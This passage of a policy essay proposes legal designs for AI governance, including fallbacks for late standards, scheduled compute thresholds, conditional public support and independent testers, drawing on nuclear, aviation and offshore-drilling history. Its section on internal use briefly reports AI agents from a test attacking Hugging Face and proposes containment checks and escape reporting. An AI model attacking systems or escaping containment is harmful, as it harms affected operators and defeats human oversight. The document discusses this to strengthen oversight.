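The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards were late. A sturdier law would fix the start date and state what applies if the standards are not ready by then. The AI Act allows the Commission to write a substitute for missing standards but does not oblige it to. Legislators could require the Commission to publish one six months before the duties begin.

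A substitute written in a hurry has its own problems. In 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was unsure whether the emergency systems meant to flood an overheating reactor core would work. According to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, the AEC issued interim criteria that June, before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Critics called them "operationally vague and meaningless". Hearings on a permanent rule took 135 days over a year and a half, and the final rule made small but important changes. The AEC lost credibility, but limits on reactor heat applied while the experts argued. Companies have to adapt twice under such a fallback, first to the rough version and then to the final one.

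Some duties need no standard. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes rules that limit what companies may do from rules that make them document, assess and report. It argues that waiting for strong evidence of harm before adopting reporting rules is self-defeating, because those rules produce the evidence. It also notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. Not every such call is insincere, and reports cannot settle what the limits should be, but the argument is a good reason to start record-keeping duties on time even when the rest of a law has to wait.

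Thresholds have the opposite problem, since they stay fixed while the technology changes. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations drifts out of date because officials must act each time to lower it. A law could reverse this default by lowering the threshold on a schedule unless officials publish reasons to keep it.

If the threshold of 10^25 operations halved every year, it would be 2.5 × 10^24 after two years. If the computing needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, a model that once needed 10^25 operations would by then need 1.25 × 10^24. It would still fall below the threshold, but by a factor of two, compared with eight if the threshold were fixed.

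The schedule would bring in smaller developers, including some whose models pose little risk. This matters less if crossing the threshold triggers only a duty to test and document, which is partly why Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computing or cost. Frequent changes would also burden companies. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) report in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* that one government official described refreshing policy about every six months. That pace suits guidance, but it is too fast for rules that make companies rebuild their compliance systems each time.

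### Use inside companies

In all four jurisdictions, most duties begin when a developer releases a model, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a test. A better trigger would be a model's capabilities and the systems it can reach. Nuclear law offers a precedent. American universities need an NRC licence even for research reactors that sell no electricity, because the danger begins when the reactor runs.

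The equivalent moment for AI might be when a developer lets a powerful model run programs or change files outside an isolated network. From then on, the developer would keep logs, have an outsider check the containment and report any escape, even if no one was hurt. California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but not reports of incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

The main drawback is that a large laboratory runs thousands of experiments, and having to file a report on each would slow safety research as much as any other kind. The exemption for isolated experiments would therefore have to be broad. Reports on unreleased models would also contain trade secrets, and a government office that collected them would attract spies.

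### A testing body with access, money and published criteria

A legal right to test models before release would have made it unlawful for Anthropic to bypass the British testing institute, though it would probably not have prevented the White House's request to hold models back. British ministers fear that such a right would lead developers to release their models elsewhere. That risk is greater for Britain than for the EU or the United States, so the right would be safer if several countries adopted it together.

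The tester's funding also needs protection. In the 1960s the AEC was building an experimental reactor to learn what happens when a reactor loses its cooling water. It diverted money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses. The AEC's chairman called the breeder "a priority national goal". The agency's own safety staff complained. When researchers ran preliminary tests in late 1970 and early 1971, their model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water flowed through the break without reaching the core. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

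None of the seven AI cases involves such a direct transfer from safety to growth. Fixing budgets for several years or charging the industry a levy would make such a transfer harder. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, investigators recommended funding offshore safety regulation from industry royalties and fees. Congress raised the regulator's budget but never adopted the idea, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). The drawback of a levy is that it gives the regulator a reason to want its industry to grow.

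Testers also need a way to report findings that their own ministry would rather keep quiet. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*, point out that the EU's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models but has no legal autonomy, because it is part of the Commission's technology department. Giving testers a right to report directly to parliament, in confidence where necessary, would cost little.

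Published criteria would address a different failure, which is that American officials controlled releases in 2026 through private letters and an unpublished framework. Officials can keep the test questions secret and still publish what result triggers a restriction and what a company must do to lift it. Vague criteria can make a regulator too lenient as well as too harsh. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2016 that the offshore safety regulator had not defined criteria for when to take enforcement action, which put its enforcement at risk.

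Publishing a threshold lets developers aim just below it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also expects companies to resist precise triggers, because ambiguity gives them room to bargain with regulators. Officials may like ambiguity for the same reason.

### Public support tied to safety

Growth programmes in all four jurisdictions provide money, land, computing power or contracts with almost no safety conditions, although EU farm payments have carried environmental conditions for years. Mengesha proposes making access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts depend on how well a company has planned its response to an AI emergency.

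A simple model shows what such a condition can do. A company complies with a safety duty if the cost of complying, c, is no more than what it expects to lose by breaking it:

c ≤ pF + sV

Here p is the chance of a penalty, F is its size, V is the value of the public support the company receives, and s is the share of that support it loses if it breaks the duty. For illustration, let c = 10, p = 0.05, F = 100 and V = 30, with sums in millions of euros.

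| Situation | Expected penalty, pF | Support at risk, sV | Total | Does it comply at a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support carries no condition (s = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | No |
| Half the support is conditional (s = 0.5) | 5 | 15 | 20 | Yes |
| Half is conditional, enforcement postponed (p = 0) | 0 | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| Company receives no support (V = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | No |

The third row shows why conditionality is attractive. A government that postpones enforcing a law can still hold the companies it supports to the same duties through their contracts. The share of support at risk need not be large. One-sixth is enough while fines are enforced (5 + 30/6 = 10), and one-third is enough when they are not (30/3 = 10).

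The fourth row shows the weakness of relying on conditions. If V is zero, sV is zero however strict the condition is, so the government has to rely on fines again and would need to double the chance of a penalty to 10% or double the fine to 200. A leading developer that raises its money from private investors and sells mainly to private customers is close to this position, and its models worry governments most. Government purchasing extends the reach of conditions, but only to companies for which losing the contracts would matter.

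The formula also assumes that a company that breaks the duty always loses the support. If the government notices a breach only with probability q, the condition becomes c ≤ pF + qsV. With half the support at risk and q at 5%, the total is 5 + 0.05 × 15 = 5.75, and the company does not comply. For the company to comply, the government would have to notice at least a third of breaches, or two-thirds if it had postponed enforcement.

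Companies that break rules are often unlikely to be punished. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* found that the American offshore regulator rarely fined companies that missed deadlines for dismantling old wells and platforms, that fines could take years, and that its citations were essentially warnings. A government can avoid this problem by paying companies in stages, and only after an outside auditor has confirmed compliance, so the company has to show that it complied.

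Conditions also make support less effective for growth, because recipients spend part of it on compliance. Ministers who want a data centre finished will be reluctant to enforce conditions by withholding money. A government can use its purchasing power for purposes other than safety, as the Trump administration did when it cut Anthropic off after a dispute about military use.

### Separating promotion from regulation: nuclear power

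AI testers in Europe and America work inside bodies that also promote the industry. The EU's AI Office belongs to the department responsible for much of the growth programme, and the American testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Three American industries have tried to separate testing from promotion.

In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. By the early 1970s a critic had compared this to letting "the fox guard the henhouse". In 1974 Congress moved regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to a separate research agency. Growth policy helped cause the split, because President Richard Nixon, facing an oil crisis, had asked for an agency that would license plants faster.

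The NRC says in its history that its safety judgements became harder to override for the sake of development, but that is the agency's own account. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The reactor had received its operating licence 13 months earlier, with several safety issues still unresolved. The presidential inquiry's report, the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, found that the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. One NRC commissioner told the inquiry that the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

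Congress had changed the agency's mandate but kept much of its staff and habits. American plants did become safer in the following decades, but the accident prompted much of that improvement, for example in operator training, so the split cannot be credited with it.

Half a century later, Congress and the president gave part of the promotional job back to the nuclear regulator. Under its old mission statement, the agency regulated to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*. A bipartisan 2024 act required the agency to add that regulation must not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. Under the new statement, adopted in January 2025, the agency protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. In May 2025, President Trump ordered that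 the agency's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", according to the NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025).

The agency remains separate, and its staff guidance still puts safety first. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, argues in an NRC announcement of new licensing rules that the old ones "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs". Rules written for the large reactors of the 1970s may well fit small new designs badly. But ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) reported that, beyond licensing, the NRC proposes to drop a principle that has kept radiation exposure to a minimum for 50 years.

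### Aviation: a change of wording

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a dual mandate from 1958, to regulate air travel for safety and to promote it. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* traces the change in that mandate to criticism of it after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996. Congress passed the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* that October. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Air Commerce and Safety* list some small edits, such as inserting the words "safety of" before "air commerce" in one heading.

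Congress did not split the agency, and the FAA must still encourage the development of civil aviation. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they intended only to address a public perception of conflict, not to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

Flying then became much safer. Defense Daily's *Fatal U.S. Airline Accident Rate Plunges* counts 16 fatal accidents and 800 deaths among U.S. airlines in fiscal years 1994 to 1996. The FAA says the risk of death on commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits new aircraft, new rules and a joint safety team of officials and airlines that studied past accidents to find common causes. The team was formed after the same run of crashes, so its effect cannot be cleanly separated from the new mandate's, but it is a far more plausible cause than a small change in a statute's wording.

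Nobody has restored the old wording, but the conflict returned through the FAA's practice of letting manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. In October 2018 Congress pressed the agency to use such delegation fully. One Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed that month and another the following March, killing 346 people in total. A House inquiry blamed, among other things, Boeing's influence over its own oversight, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. An AI testing body that relies on developers' staff, computers and goodwill could lose its independence in much the same way, whatever its mandate.

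### Offshore drilling: a split and a merger

The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and policed safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. By October 2011 the department had divided the work among separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

The evidence on safety is mixed. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in 2023 that several reforms were strong improvements, including a bureau with a "singular focus on safety", compulsory safety management systems and tighter rules on controlling wells. But they found trends in serious incidents inconclusive, partly because such incidents are rare, and relied on their experts' judgement for much of the assessment. The reforms also came at the same time, so no one can say how much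 the split contributed.

The new safety bureau took years to work well. In 2016 the GAO found that it had not fully fixed weaknesses in investigation and enforcement that predated the spill. 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle* says a later review found the bureau had met every criterion for the restructuring, after a programme of more than 180 reforms.

On 10 July 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, reunited the leasing and safety bureaus. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* gives duplicated management as a reason and says the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. It keeps the safety regulations in force, leaves revenue collection separate, and tells the new director to expand inspections and report within a year.

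The Interior Department's further argument, that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operations and not the old agency's organisation, is only partly right. The National Academies say that the independent studies all focused on failures of management, organisation and regulation, and the presidential commission on the spill found that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety oversight. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that former investigators warned that recombining the bureaus could harm oversight. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Jared Huffman's office, reports that leading Democrats requested a GAO investigation. It is too early to know whether safety will suffer.

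One secretary's order created the offshore split, and another largely undid it. A statute created the nuclear split, and politicians later changed the agency's mission but kept the agency. An AI testing body's independence would therefore probably last longer if it were set by statute rather than by ministerial decision. The three cases give little evidence that separation alone makes an industry safer. The best argument for separation is still that the AEC, without it, took money from safety research and hid the results of a failed test.

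### Objections to coherence as an ideal

Clear priorities can stop a law from passing. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that people can often agree on a measure without agreeing on its purpose. A bill that promises both innovation and safety can win votes from legislators who would disagree if they had to rank the two.

A vague law can become strict if outsiders can go to court to enforce it, as happened with the US National Environmental Policy Act. The Act, signed in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their work but left them broad discretion. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss the environment in licensing hearings only if someone raised it. Environmental groups sued over a plant on the Chesapeake Bay, and in July 1971 a court said that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation"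 made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC did not appeal. Under California's frontier AI law only the attorney general can sue, so its ambiguities are more likely to remain. Legislators who cannot agree on a priority could agree on who may enforce the law, though lawsuits cause delays, as power companies complained at the time of the AEC case.

Another objection is that a tightly designed package adapts badly. Mengesha warns that policies built on a single forecast tend either to stall because the parties can't agree on the forecast, or to fail because the future turns out differently. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe warned that harmonised rules can sink to the weakest standard everyone will accept, and wanted to leave room for governments to set stricter rules. Overlap between regulators can also be useful, since one may catch what another misses.

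This is a strong objection to designing everything at once, but it applies less to the seven requirements because most of them can be added separately. The moving threshold and the fallback for late standards are there because forecasts fail. The fixed minimum is most open to the objection. A test period that made sense in 2026 might be useless if developers came to release a new version every week, so even the minimum would need a review date.

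The hardest objection to answer is that a government can become coherent by putting growth first. American nuclear policy has moved in this direction since 2024. The mission statement, the president's order and the new licensing rules fit together better than the earlier policies did, and the proposal to drop the radiation principle fits them too. The offshore merger is also meant to bring "greater unity". Both fields may have improved by the tests of coherence, consistency and congruence, but it is uncertain whether anyone is better protected. A less coherent set of policies can be safer if it includes an independent inspector and the more coherent alternative does not.

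The requirements therefore aim to protect the reach, enforcement and resources of safety provisions, and coherence matters only as far as it helps with that. They can't make a government care about safety, or stop a majority from abolishing a minimum test period or cutting a tester's budget. But the majority would have to change a published number or a statute, which opponents can see and contest, whereas a threshold can drift for years without a vote.
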